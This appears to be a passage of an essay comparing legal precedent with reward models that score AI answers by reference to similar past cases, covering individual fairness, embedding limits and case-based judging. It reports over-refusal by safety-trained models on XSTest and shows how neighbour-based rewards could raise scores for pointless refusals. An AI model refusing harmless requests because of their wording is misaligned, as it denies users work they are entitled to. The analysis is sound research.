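Among the consequences that might justify consistency, the encyclopedia first considers its effect on people's expectations. People plan around past decisions, so a court that abandons one may upset their plans. But a past decision does not by itself entitle anyone to expect the same decision again. A company that buys stationery from a supplier in January has not promised to do so again in June. Expectations become legitimate once an institution has a practice of following its past decisions, but the argument is circular unless something else justifies that practice.

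Predictability is one reason to treat like cases alike. People who can work out how a court is likely to rule can keep within the law, even if some of the rulings are mistaken. According to the encyclopedia, this supports following some wrong decisions, though not as strictly as many common-law courts do, because predictability has to be weighed against how bad the decision is. Marmor adds that predictability matters more in some areas than in others. People should be able to predict their taxes, since they need to calculate what their business will cost them. Criminals have no similar claim to know their exact sentence in advance, as long as it is within the fair range.

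Marmor also considers the appearance of justice as a reason to treat like cases alike. The robber with the longer sentence may suspect that the judge was prejudiced, and uniform sentences would remove the suspicion. Marmor thinks this reason is usually weak. Published reasons and a right of appeal may reassure people better, and a prejudiced judge can easily find a difference between the cases to justify unequal sentences.

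A reward model has no litigants, so its judgments mainly affect the AI system's users, indirectly, through the answers the system learns to give. The effect is more direct if developers also use the reward model to choose which of several answers to show. Suppose one parent asks about a child's dose of medicine in fluent English and another asks the same question in broken English. If the reward model judges answers to the second wording less accurately, the system may learn to give the second parent worse advice. That parent would then have a real complaint about unequal treatment by one institution. The remedy is to give both parents good advice, since giving them the same bad advice would satisfy only the formal principle.

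Expectations are a weaker reason to follow precedent in reward models than in law. Users can't rely on rewards they don't see. A business may rely on how a system behaves, but developers can protect that reliance by announcing changes or keeping an older version available, so they don't need to preserve a wrong score in the reward model.

Predictability is a stronger reason to treat like cases alike, and Marmor's contrast applies here too. A clinic that uses an AI system to draft advice needs to know what the system will do, but someone testing different wordings to extract instructions for a poison has no claim to predictable results. As for appearances, consistent rewards can't reassure users who never see them.

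Marmor's principle is strongest for the remaining questions, which have no single right answer. If it makes no difference whether an answer gives a patient's weight in kilograms or pounds first, following the earlier choice doesn't make the answer less accurate and spares users needless variation. The principle is weaker for a question such as whether an infant can take an adult dose, which does have a right answer.

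### An exact condition based on distance

Researchers in machine learning have turned the principle into a mathematical condition, which they call individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed it for programs that classify people, for example to decide who sees which credit card advertisement. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$. For every two people $x$ and $x'$, the program must satisfy

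$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ measures how different the people are for the task, and $D$ measures how different their chances are. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example of two college applicants with similar grades and test scores, so their distance is 0.01. The program gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other, who comes from a less wealthy family, a 0.7 chance. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times the permitted 0.01.

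The same idea can apply to reward scores. Let $x$ and $x'$ each stand for a question together with its answer, and let $L$ be a constant that sets how quickly scores may change:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, the standard way to limit how steeply a function can rise or fall. Dwork and colleagues build the scale into $d$, so they need no separate constant.

The usefulness of this condition depends on how distance is measured. Suppose developers use one minus cosine similarity. In the simplified calculation earlier, replacing "adult" with "infant" in a 60-word text gave a similarity of 0.983, which is a distance of 1/60. If the adult answer deserves 2.0 and the infant answer −1.0, the condition allows the right scores only if $L$ is at least 180. But with $L = 180$, the scores of two texts with a similarity of 0.95 may differ by as much as 9 points, so the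 condition rules out very little. With $L = 10$, the adult and infant scores could differ by at most about 0.17. No value of $L$ solves the problem, because the distance can be just as small for a dangerous change as for a harmless one.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding the distance is among the hardest parts of their approach. Ideally it would reflect how similar people really are for the task. Failing that, they suggest using society's best approximation, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and keeping it public and open to revision. An embedding distance meets none of these descriptions. Developers usually take it from a network trained for another purpose, and most users could not inspect it in any useful way.

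### Fleisher's criticism

Fleisher argues that the condition can't define fairness, whatever distance we choose. A program that rejects every college applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can still complain that it is unfair. The program meets the condition because, as Dwork and colleagues note, giving everyone the same probabilities always does. They avoid useless programs by also requiring the smallest possible loss, but this works only if someone specifies the loss well.

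Choosing a better distance would also require moral judgment. Fleisher compares a university that learns to favour white applicants from its own discriminatory records with one that adjusts black applicants' test scores to offset unequal access to preparation. Each can choose a distance under which it treats similar people similarly. To explain why the first is worse, we have to decide which uses of race are fair, and the condition presupposes that decision. This is a mathematical version of Westen's objection. Fleisher allows that a distance may still be a useful way to collect fairness judgments people have already made.

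Some researchers try to learn the distance from people's judgments of who is similar. Fleisher warns that these judgments contain shared biases, and that collecting more of them removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Similarly, if most people who compare AI answers overlook that an infant needs a smaller dose, a distance learned from their judgments will put the adult and infant questions close together, even if more judgments are collected.

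Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Both scored 1300 on the SAT admissions test. Claire then retakes it and gets 1320, but the committee still can't choose. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then Bridget is as far from it as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But Claire's application has improved, so she must be closer than before, and no set of distances can meet all three conditions.

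The argument treats indecision as equal distance, an assumption one could reject. Two applicants can be very different and still be hard to rank. The objection is more serious for the reward, because it places every answer on a single scale. If one answer is kinder and another more complete, and a small improvement to either would not settle which is better, no pair of scores represents that judgment accurately.

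Sharp limits cause a different problem. Fleisher notes that a strict distance-based rule would forbid a minimum driving age, since people a day either side of it are almost identical. The same problem arises for rewards, because an answer that exceeds a maximum daily dose can differ from a safe answer by one digit. In *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2018) conclude from a formal analysis of Aristotle, Hart and others that the maxim is always either unhelpful or pernicious as a principle of theory. This may be too strong, given how useful comparisons are for finding errors.

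Fleisher concludes that the condition is one tool among several. A clear violation is evidence that a program is unfair, provided the distance measure is sound. Satisfying the condition is weaker evidence that a program is fair.

### When averaging lowers error

Developers might still average over neighbours simply to make scores more accurate. The following calculation, which is not from any of the works discussed, shows when this would work. It uses the textbook rule that expected squared error is variance plus squared bias, where variance measures random error and bias is how far off a method is on average.

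Suppose the reward model's score for a new case has no bias and a variance of 1. The program averages it with the scores of three neighbours, giving all four equal weight. Each neighbour's score has the same variance, but its true reward is higher than the new case's by $d$. The average then has a bias of $3d/4$. If the four errors are independent, its variance is $1/4$, so

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{9d^2}{16}$$

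The new case's own score has an expected squared error of 1, so averaging is better only if $d^2 < 4/3$, that is, if $d$ is below about 1.15.

Independence is unlikely when one reward model scores several near-copies, as in RewardFusion. If the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average is $(1 + 3\rho)/4$. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.85, and the limit on $d$ falls to about 0.52. For $n$ neighbours, averaging helps only if

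$$d < \sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

| Number of neighbours | Limit on $d$, independent errors | Limit on $d$, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.45 |

More neighbours make the limit stricter, because they add bias faster than they remove random error. The possible gain is also small when errors are correlated. Even if the three neighbours are perfectly equivalent ($d = 0$), the expected squared error falls only from 1 to 0.85.

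The possible loss is much larger. If the typical error is one point and an infant case that deserves −1.0 has three adult neighbours that deserve 2.0, then $d = 3$. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging gives an expected squared error of about 5.9. If all other cases have perfectly equivalent neighbours, averaging does more harm than good overall once about 3% of cases have misleading neighbours like these. With independent errors, the threshold is about 15%.

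These numbers are pessimistic in one respect, because they were calculated as if every neighbour's true reward differed from the new case's in the same direction. If some neighbours deserve higher scores than the new case and others lower ones, the biases partly cancel. Squared error also counts mistakes that may not affect training, such as raising the scores of all the answers to a question by the same amount. The program could tolerate a larger $d$ if it averaged recorded outcomes from different people, whose errors are probably less correlated.

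### Three meanings of consistency

People who call a reward model consistent may have any of these properties in mind:

- It gives the same score when someone rewords a question or answer without changing the meaning.
- It gives different scores to cases that differ in a relevant way.
- Its scores agree with those it gave to the same or equivalent cases in the past.

A reward model can have the first and third properties without being any use. Suppose it always returns the same number:

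$$r(x) = k \quad \text{for every } x$$

A reward model that gives every output the same score $k$ is unaffected by rewording and scores consistently from one day to the next. It also satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every distance and every $L$, since any two scores differ by zero. But it gives an adult dose the same score whether the patient is an adult or an infant, and a system trained only on its rewards would learn nothing about which answers are better.

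Averaging over neighbours can push scores in this direction. Suppose the adult answer correctly scores 2.0 and the infant answer correctly scores −1.0, and each is the other's only neighbour, with a similarity of 0.98. RewardFusion's formula turns the scores into 0.52 and 0.48. The gap shrinks from 3.0 to about 0.03, which erases a difference that matters. If the texts were paraphrases with the same true reward, this shrinkage would be an improvement.

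The third property can also conflict with the other two. If a reward model underrated one wording of a question last month, correcting that score will bring it into line with the scores for other wordings but make it differ from last month's. Developers who measure only agreement with earlier scores would count the correction as a failure.

A test of whether a reward model treats like cases alike may reveal little about whether it can tell different cases apart. Contrast Instructions tests the second ability by checking whether the model scores the right pairing of question and answer strictly higher than the wrong one. A model that gives every answer the same score would get 0% on it, but would get a perfect result on a test made up only of paraphrases.

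## Surface similarity and relevant similarity

To treat different cases differently, a judge or a program has to know which similarities matter. Surface similarity is likeness in wording, topic or form, which may not affect the right outcome. Relevant similarity is likeness in the features that determine the right outcome. Some legal theorists think nobody can recognise relevant similarity without already having a rule. If so, comparing cases seems pointless.

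### The sceptical argument

*Analogy and Exemplary Reasoning in Legal Discourse* retells an old joke about a railway ticket collector who has to decide which pets need a ticket. He rules that cats and rabbits are dogs, but that a tortoise is an insect and travels free. His categories are zoologically wrong, but they might be a sensible way to set fares if what matters is how much trouble an animal causes on a train.

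Alexander and Sherwin argue that every comparison between cases depends on such a standard. Any two cases are alike in infinitely many respects, so a judge needs a rule or principle to pick out the similarities that matter. But once she has a rule, she can apply it directly to the new case, and the comparison adds nothing.

The claim about countless resemblances has an exact version, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe called the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose there are $n$ possible cases, and count every set of cases as a property that its members share. To build a set containing two particular cases, we include both and then choose freely whether to include each of the other $n-2$. Any two cases therefore share exactly

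$$2^{\,n-2}$$

properties. With five possible cases, every pair shares eight. The question about an adult's dose has as many properties in common with the question about an infant's as with a paraphrase of itself. One pair can be more alike than the other only if some properties count for more.

The sceptics also worry that judges hide their real reasons. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* gives the example of a 1914 decision in which the Supreme Court of California held the owner of a lift to the same high standard of care as a common carrier, such as a railway. A note in the *Yale Law Journal* called the analogy evident, because passengers in both trust their lives to whoever operates the vehicle. This policy reason explains why the lift resembles a train in the way that matters. The court discussed earlier cases at length but never gave this reason, so a reader who disagreed would not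 have known what to argue against.

### Seeing the likeness first

Defenders of analogy reply that people can recognise a relevant likeness before they can state a rule. Levi held that legal reasoning starts when someone sees a similarity between cases, although he thought lawyers and judges had a lot of freedom in choosing which similarities to stress. Lloyd Weinreb goes further and holds that comparing examples neither presupposes nor states a general rule.

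Sunstein sees an advantage in leaving the rule unstated. Judges who agree that two cases are alike can decide the second without agreeing on a full theory of why, and the law develops in small steps. Scott Brewer, by contrast, wants judges to work out the rule. On his account, a judge notices a likeness, proposes a rule that would explain it, and tests the rule against the cases, revising the rule or her first impression until the two agree.

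Brewer's procedure makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but a preference for one side could still have shaped the first impression. Schauer and Spellman point out that Brewer's answer to the sceptics works only if the testing leaves a judge with fewer possible outcomes than announcing a new rule would.

In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander calls people "mystics" if they think legal training lets lawyers grasp relevant similarities directly. Schauer and Spellman defend a version of that view. They concede that every analogy depends on some principle, but deny that people have to retrieve it consciously. An expert chess player doesn't recite principles before each move, and a musician can hear that a note is flat without knowing the theory of hearing.

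One striking example compares the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s with Nazis. Most people would find the comparison offensive, but a lawyer who knows American free speech law sees at once that in both cases officials tried to stop a march because of the marchers' views.

This expertise is knowledge of a field. Schauer and Spellman find no evidence that lawyers are better than other people at analogies in general, and they cite a study in which legal education had no statistically significant effect on verbal reasoning, including analogies. People who have learned to solve a problem in one field often fail to notice that the same solution works in another. Experts may use analogies less than beginners, because they know the theory and can apply it directly.

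I think this answers the sceptics' claim about how people reason, but not their demand for justification.

A judge who can't say which principle guided her cannot show that her perception was right. An embedding network has a similar problem because it rates texts as similar without identifying a principle. An expert's training gives some reason to trust her unexplained judgements, but the same reason applies to the network only if someone has trained it on the distinctions that matter in the field.

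Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, supports the practice for reasons that don't depend on its logic. Studying earlier cases gives a judge more data and the combined efforts of many judges. It also corrects a tendency to discount earlier decisions and keeps legal change gradual. The first two benefits could carry over to a reward model that consults many people's verdicts, provided the verdicts concern relevantly similar cases.

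### A cabin on a steamboat

In June 1889, Harry Adams took an overnight steamboat from New York to Albany. He locked his cabin door and fastened the windows, but a thief stole $160 from his clothes, apparently by reaching through a window. Nobody proved that the steamboat company had been careless. An innkeeper would have had to repay the money anyway, because the common law made innkeepers liable as insurers of their guests' belongings. A railway would not have had to repay it, according to an earlier New York decision about a passenger who lost money from a sleeping berth.

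In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* (1896), Judge O'Brien called the steamer "a floating inn" and held the company liable, although on the surface a railway berth is the better match. The steamer passenger and the railway passenger had both paid to travel on public transport and lost their money at night during the journey, whereas an inn does not move. A search for texts with similar facts would probably find the railway case first.

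O'Brien gives the reason for the innkeeper rule before he makes the comparison. Guests have to place unusual trust in an innkeeper, who has the temptation and the opportunity to rob them. He found the same conditions on the steamer. Sceptics such as the American judge Richard Posner therefore treat such decisions as policy judgments. Weinreb uses *Adams* as the common-law example in the chapter *Steamboats, Broadcast Transmissions, and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2012), but thinks a judge can settle the comparison without considering the policy.

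Neither reading fits the opinion perfectly. Temptation and opportunity don't distinguish the cabin from the berth, because a passenger asleep in an open berth is even easier to rob, so O'Brien needed other differences. The steamboat company had taken entire charge of the traveller, while a sleeping car was an optional extra for people who already had a railway ticket. He added that nobody in an open berth expects the security of a locked room. He also argued that sleeping cars were modern. But he described the steamers as "modern floating palaces", so novelty was a poor reason to treat them differently.

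O'Brien knew from the policy roughly what to look for, and comparing the cabin with both precedents helped him find the facts that separated them. This is closer to Brewer's account than to the sceptics' view that a judge applies a finished rule.

The law also allowed more than two answers. In *Blum v. Southern Pullman Palace Car Co*, a federal court in Tennessee had held in 1876 that a sleeping-car company was not liable as an innkeeper, but had to keep watch at night and take reasonable care to prevent theft. The court reached this middle position by working out what such a company could fairly owe its passengers. Averaging the innkeeper's and the railway's liability would not have provided that justification.

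In *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law*, Lamond (2014) distinguishes analogies that help to classify a new situation from those that borrow an answer from elsewhere in the law. He thinks analogies that borrow from a different legal doctrine are the most vulnerable to the sceptics' criticism. *Adams* seems to involve classification, since the judge had to decide whether to treat a new kind of business as an inn, but the judge also brought a rule from the law of innkeepers into the law of carriers.

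### A phone in a pocket

More than a century later, police arrested David Riley for possessing concealed and loaded guns, took a smartphone from his pocket and searched it without a warrant. Photographs on the phone helped to convict him over an earlier shooting. American police may search a person they arrest, and the US Supreme Court had allowed them to look inside a cigarette packet from an arrested man's pocket. A California court upheld the search of Riley's phone under a state precedent that allowed such searches if the phone was immediately associated with the arrested person.

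A phone and a cigarette packet are both small objects that people carry in their pockets. Police search people they arrest to find weapons and to stop them destroying evidence. In *Riley v. California*, Chief Justice Roberts (2014) asked whether these reasons applied to the data on a phone, instead of relying on the phone's similarity to other objects in a pocket. Data can't injure an officer, and once the police have secured the phone, its owner can no longer delete anything.

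The search also intruded much more on privacy. A phone can hold years of photographs, messages and location records. Roberts observed that anyone carrying that much paper would have to drag a trunk behind them, and the Court had already required a warrant to search a trunk. This gave him a more relevant comparison than the cigarette packet. He also thought the name "cell phone" was misleading, because people could just as easily call the device a camera, a diary or a map. When a program compares texts, the name someone uses for an object affects which stored cases are close.

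*Riley* supports the sceptics better than *Adams* does, because the Court openly tested the old rule against its justifications. But the California court also had a rule, which depended on where the phone was. A judge who follows a rule can still rely on a surface feature if the rule refers to one.

The case also raises a problem for relying on trained perception to decide which similarities are relevant. The judges on both courts were legal experts, yet they treated the same phone differently. When experts disagree, someone has to say which features matter and why.

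### Reminding and judging

Psychologists have found that people often recall cases by one kind of similarity but trust another. In a study reported in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), people read a set of stories. About a week later, they read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind.

In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk but misses because his arrow has no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One kind of new story kept similar characters and objects but changed how the events fitted together. Another kept the pattern of events but replaced the hunter and the hawk with two countries. One country's missiles are badly aimed, and the other offers to sell it some computers.

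People were much more likely to recall an old story when the new one had similar characters and objects. But when they judged how well one story supported conclusions about another, they considered such matches weak and gave higher ratings to pairs with the same pattern of events.

Expertise changes which similarities people notice. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems about the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students tended to group problems that used the same physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and the other an inclined plane.

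The groups were small, but the result fits Schauer and Spellman's account. However, the doctoral students had spent years learning which laws solve which problems. A program that has only read a lot of text about physics or medicine may have had no comparable training in judging which differences change an answer.

*Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (Blass and Forbus) applies MAC/FAC, a model of human memory, to Illinois cases about wrongs such as assault and trespass. MAC/FAC first makes a quick but crude comparison between a list of numbers for the new case and one for every stored case. It then passes up to three stored cases to a slower program, which lines up the people and events in each with those in the new case and checks whether they have the same relationships.

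The slower second stage can reject a case that only looks similar. But if the right precedent is not among the three cases from the first stage, the second stage cannot consider it in that round. An ordinary nearest-neighbour reward has only something like the first stage, so it uses the match it retrieves without checking whether that match is sound.

### What an embedding leaves out

Blass and Forbus record an assault as a relation between Fred, Rick and a punch, in that order. Exchanging the two names produces a different claim, with a different person liable. In the simplified embedding described earlier, which averages one fixed vector per word, the order makes no difference:

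$$\frac{v_{\text{Fred}} + v_{\text{assaulted}} + v_{\text{Rick}}}{3} = \frac{v_{\text{Rick}} + v_{\text{assaulted}} + v_{\text{Fred}}}{3}$$

The two sentences have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Current networks read each word in context, so they can tell the sentences apart, but the distance between the two may not reflect the difference in liability.

Numbers cause a related problem, because answers with close values may need different verdicts. If a drug's daily maximum is 4,000 milligrams, answers recommending 1,000 and 3,900 are both within the limit, but one recommending 4,100 exceeds it. A network that perfectly captured the size of each number would still place 3,900 closer to 4,100 than to 1,000.

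Negation is hard for a similar reason. A sentence and its denial have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings can be very close, as in the earlier example about grant funding. This similarity is useful for finding documents about grants but misleading for checking whether an answer is true.

A single measure of distance also can't represent likeness that depends on the issue, such as a knife's likeness to a gun as a weapon and to a teaspoon as cutlery. Suppose an embedding tries to respect both comparisons by giving "knife" a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of the others. The angle between "knife" and either of them is then about 18 degrees, so "gun" and "teaspoon" can be at most twice that far apart. Their similarity must be at least

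$$2(0.95)^2 - 1 = 0.805$$

The program has to treat guns and teaspoons as fairly similar, although they are not alike on either issue. This gives the sceptics' argument some mathematical support, because a distance that stays the same whatever the issue has to be a compromise between different standards of relevance.

The number of embedding dimensions also limits which cases a search can return together. If embeddings have two dimensions and we ignore their length, each case is a point on a circle. With six stored cases, the two nearest to any new case are always next to each other on the circle, so a search for two neighbours can return only six of the fifteen possible pairs, however good the network's training.

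More dimensions allow more combinations, but there is still a limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, and built a test from questions about who likes what. Leading embedding models did badly on it, even though the questions were very simple and needed no reasoning. The limit matters for precedent because the same stored answers may need to be grouped by drug for one question, by age for another and by writing style for a third.

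### Similar cases and cited cases

The same distinction arises in legal search. Shu, Demeter and colleagues (2024), in *LawLLM*, argue that embedding-based searches find similar cases, which are not necessarily precedents. They count an earlier case as a precedent only if judges considered it when deciding the later one, and note that such a case may look unrelated at first. This definition is looser than the legal one, because judges also consider decisions that don't bind them.

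To teach a language model the difference, Shu and colleagues gave it a case and had it pick the one real precedent from ten candidates. The other nine were similar cases that were not precedents. The researchers report that the trained model did better than every other system they tested, including GPT-4.

All nine wrong options come from a search for similar cases, while the precedent comes from a record of which cases judges used. If the precedent is usually the option least like the new case, a model could score well by picking whichever option is least similar, without learning anything about legal relevance. Random choice also succeeds 30% or 50% of the time in the more lenient versions of the test, where three or five of the ten options are correct.

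In a separate test of finding similar cases, Shu and colleagues treat the closest case in the embedding search as the right answer. A high score therefore shows only agreement with the embedding, which may itself be wrong.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) found that many newer language models still have particular trouble identifying relevant precedents. It tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false items based on the work of Korean courts. In the precedent items, a model read the facts of a dispute and judged a proposed selection of relevant cases. The wrong options were unrelated cases, so the result does not measure how often models mistake close look-alikes for relevant cases. Across the benchmark, the most prominent failure was leaving out important legal information.

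### Reactions to wording

Reward models can be sensitive to surface features even without added neighbours. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by changing the inputs to reward models in ways that should not alter which answer is better. Small changes substantially reduced the accuracy of leading models and sometimes pushed it well below chance. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' results for synonyms and altered characters.

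Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can also treat a harmless request as dangerous because of its wording. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe questions outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. The researchers suggested that models had learned to react too strongly to particular words.

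Both models are long out of date, so those results are weak evidence of how often current systems refuse. The contrast between them still shows that a model can refuse dangerous questions without refusing every question containing "kill".

Neighbour-based rewards could bring the mistake back. Suppose a stored case pairs the question "How do I kill a business rival?" with a refusal that deserves a high score. A new user asks "How do I kill a Python process?" and gets the same 40-word refusal. The two questions share five of their seven words, so the joined texts share 45 of 47. In the simplified calculation, their similarity is 45/47, or about 0.96, which is above RewardFusion's threshold. The high score for the justified refusal would then raise the score for the pointless one.

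Most of the misleading similarity here comes from the repeated refusal. Comparing the questions separately from the answers would help, although the questions also share most of their words.

### Repairs

One remedy is to train on pairs that show which differences matter, as Shen and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a reward model on contrast pairs. Wu and colleagues instead trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This also made the models more robust to other kinds of rewording, and roughly halved the accuracy they lost to rewording on one difficult set of conversations.

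Developers need both paraphrases and contrasts, because training on paraphrases alone could teach a model to give everything the same score, and training on contrasts alone may make it too sensitive to small changes. Someone also has to decide whether each pair is a paraphrase or a contrast.

The same approach can change the embedding. Training uses three texts at a time: an anchor $a$, a text $p$ that should be close to it, and a text $n$ that should be further away. With a distance $d$ and a required margin $m$, a common loss is

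$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + d(a,p) - d(a,n)\big)$$

Suppose the anchor is a question about an infant's dose, $p$ is the same question about "my eight-month-old", and $n$ is the same question about an adult. If the anchor is 0.10 from $p$ and 0.02 from $n$, the adult question is wrongly the closer one. With a margin of 0.05, the loss is 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.13. If training changes the distances to 0.03 for $p$ and 0.09 for $n$, the loss falls to zero.

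This teaches the network that age matters for doses. The network may also learn to treat questions about adults and infants as dissimilar when age is irrelevant, unless the training includes examples of those too. MemReward's modest advantage over fixed similarity measures is mildly encouraging.

Blass and Forbus use outcomes to decide which cases belong together. Their program merges a new case with a stored one only if lining up the two would have predicted the new case's known outcome. After many merges, it keeps the facts that most of the cases share. This is meant to remove details such as names and places and leave the elements of the legal claim.

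If a new case matches the general pattern except for one missing fact, one version of the program treats that fact as a required element of the claim and decides that nobody is liable. This is a simple form of distinguishing, and it fails when an irrelevant detail remains in the pattern after the merging. Blass and Forbus compare this to learning that dinner is an evening meal and then encountering a festive dinner in the afternoon.

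A more direct repair is to restrict the search to cases that share a relevant feature. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TeachGrade*, do this for marking students' answers. Their program estimates how complete each step of a new answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It looks first for stored steps with a similar level of completion, and only then ranks them by the words they share. For two texts with word sets $T_1$ and $T_2$, the similarity is

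$$\frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{\sqrt{|T_1|\,|T_2|}}$$

Suppose a question asks what happens in a circuit when the resistance rises. One student writes "the current falls because the resistance rises", and another writes "the current rises because the resistance falls". Both answers use the same six words, so their similarity is 1, even though only the first is right. If a teacher gave the first full marks and the second none, their completion levels would be 1 and 0, and the program would normally keep them apart.

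The program divides the completion scale into tenths. For a step it judges 80% complete, it starts with stored steps near 70%, 80% and 90%, taking up to two from each group. If it finds fewer than six, it relaxes these limits.

On 1,306 answers in four subjects, the full method reached an agreement score of 80.2 with teachers, where 100 is perfect. Choosing examples by text similarity, with a mixture of low, middle and high marks, gave 76.0, and choosing them only to cover the range of marks gave 73.3. But the full method also uses a written summary of the teachers' marking habits and judges each answer twice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the completion filter contributed.

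The filter is also circular. A stored step's completion is roughly the share of the available marks that the teacher gave it, so the program estimates how good the new step is and then looks for precedents with about that outcome. A court that did this would mostly find cases confirming its first impression. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first estimate can bring back unsuitable cases. The second judgment still matched the teacher's mark on 62.7% of steps, up from 60.1% for the first, so the retrieved cases did not simply confirm the first estimate.

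A filter based on the facts of a case would avoid this circularity. In the painkiller example, a program could compare questions about infants only with other questions about infants. It could get the patient's age from the question without first predicting whether the answer was good. Developers would still have to know that age matters for doses, and they would need a different filter for questions about tax.

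## What happens when language models judge with past cases in view

A program that compares infants only with infants works because developers decided in advance that age matters. Another approach is to give a language model the text of the past cases and the new one, and ask it for a verdict. If a stored question was about an adult and the new one is about an infant, the model can in principle use that difference to distinguish the cases, which an average of scores can't do.

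The drawback is that nobody sets how much each past case counts. A formula such as RewardFusion's fixes each neighbour's weight, but when a language model judges, a past verdict might make the same verdict more likely, make it less likely or have no effect. To find out which, researchers have to change the past cases and measure how the model's verdicts change.

### Collections of judged cases

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) borrows its argument for using cases from Hart. A town council's rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it leaves open whether roller skates or an ambulance may enter. Decisions about such cases gradually clarify what the rule means. A rule requiring an AI system to be fair leaves much more open, so the paper proposes that people judge concrete examples as well as vote on principles. A language model would write the examples. The paper notes that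 the model might write mostly typical ones, when people need examples where the rule's application is disputed.

A year earlier, *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had described how to build such a collection. The researchers started with 33 legal questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt.

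Twenty legal experts then met in small online workshops to discuss which type of answer would suit each question. The five types included a refusal, general advice, a detailed answer citing specific laws and a request for more information. The experts also named the facts that affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates and whether any of its users are minors. GPT-4 used these facts to write new versions of each question, changing one fact in each. Members of the public were to rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of answer would be.

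The new versions resemble the contrast pairs that Shen and colleagues used to train a reward model, because they keep the situation but change a fact that experts consider relevant. The experts' lists of relevant facts are less precise than the factors in legal models, since they don't record which answer each fact favours.

The project's web page at the University of Washington explains why the public should judge the cases. People who disagree with a verdict may still accept it if they think the process was legitimate, which would give the verdicts something like practical authority. The page leaves for future work the question of how an AI system would find and apply these precedents.

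### Choosing precedents before deciding

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, supplied a procedure for applying past decisions. The version they presented in 2025 has three steps:

1. An embedding search finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of these cases as a precedent or as not applicable, which Chen and Zhang compare to distinguishing it.
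3. The most common outcome among the chosen precedents becomes the decision, and the closest precedent settles a tie.

A plain nearest-neighbour vote has no equivalent of the second step.

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. One was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as one of two groups would, either people who had seen toxic posts online or people who had also been targets of them. For comparison, other participants worked from written rules, either the community's guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. The researchers ran both versions with people and with GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the gain in accuracy from using past cases instead of rules, in percentage points.

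| Whose decisions | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Some of these gains rest on little evidence. People judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, so the 23.3-point gain for people there comes from ten comments. On the toxicity task, each group's past ratings can show that one group rates posts more harshly than the other, but the written rules can't because they were the same for both groups.

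It is also unclear how much the second step contributes. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of a vote among all the retrieved cases, but do not report testing whether choosing among them is more accurate. Their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo set a low standard for relevance, since a past decision counts if the new comment has some similarities to the old one. The model also sees the old decision while judging its relevance, so it could pick cases with the outcome it was already likely to give.

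A further comparison bears on whether precedents should bind. After choosing precedents, each participant also gave a decision of their own, which didn't have to match them. In the four groups where past cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The improvement appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the result. In r/AmItheAsshole the opposite happened, and free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. (The researchers couldn't repeat this with GPT-4 Turbo, because the cases did not all fit into one prompt.)

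In most groups, people predicted a community's verdicts better by deferring to precedents than by using their own judgment. This makes precedents good evidence of what the community will decide. Accuracy here means agreement with what the moderators or raters did, so the result doesn't show that the community decides well.

### Cases as illustrations in safety training

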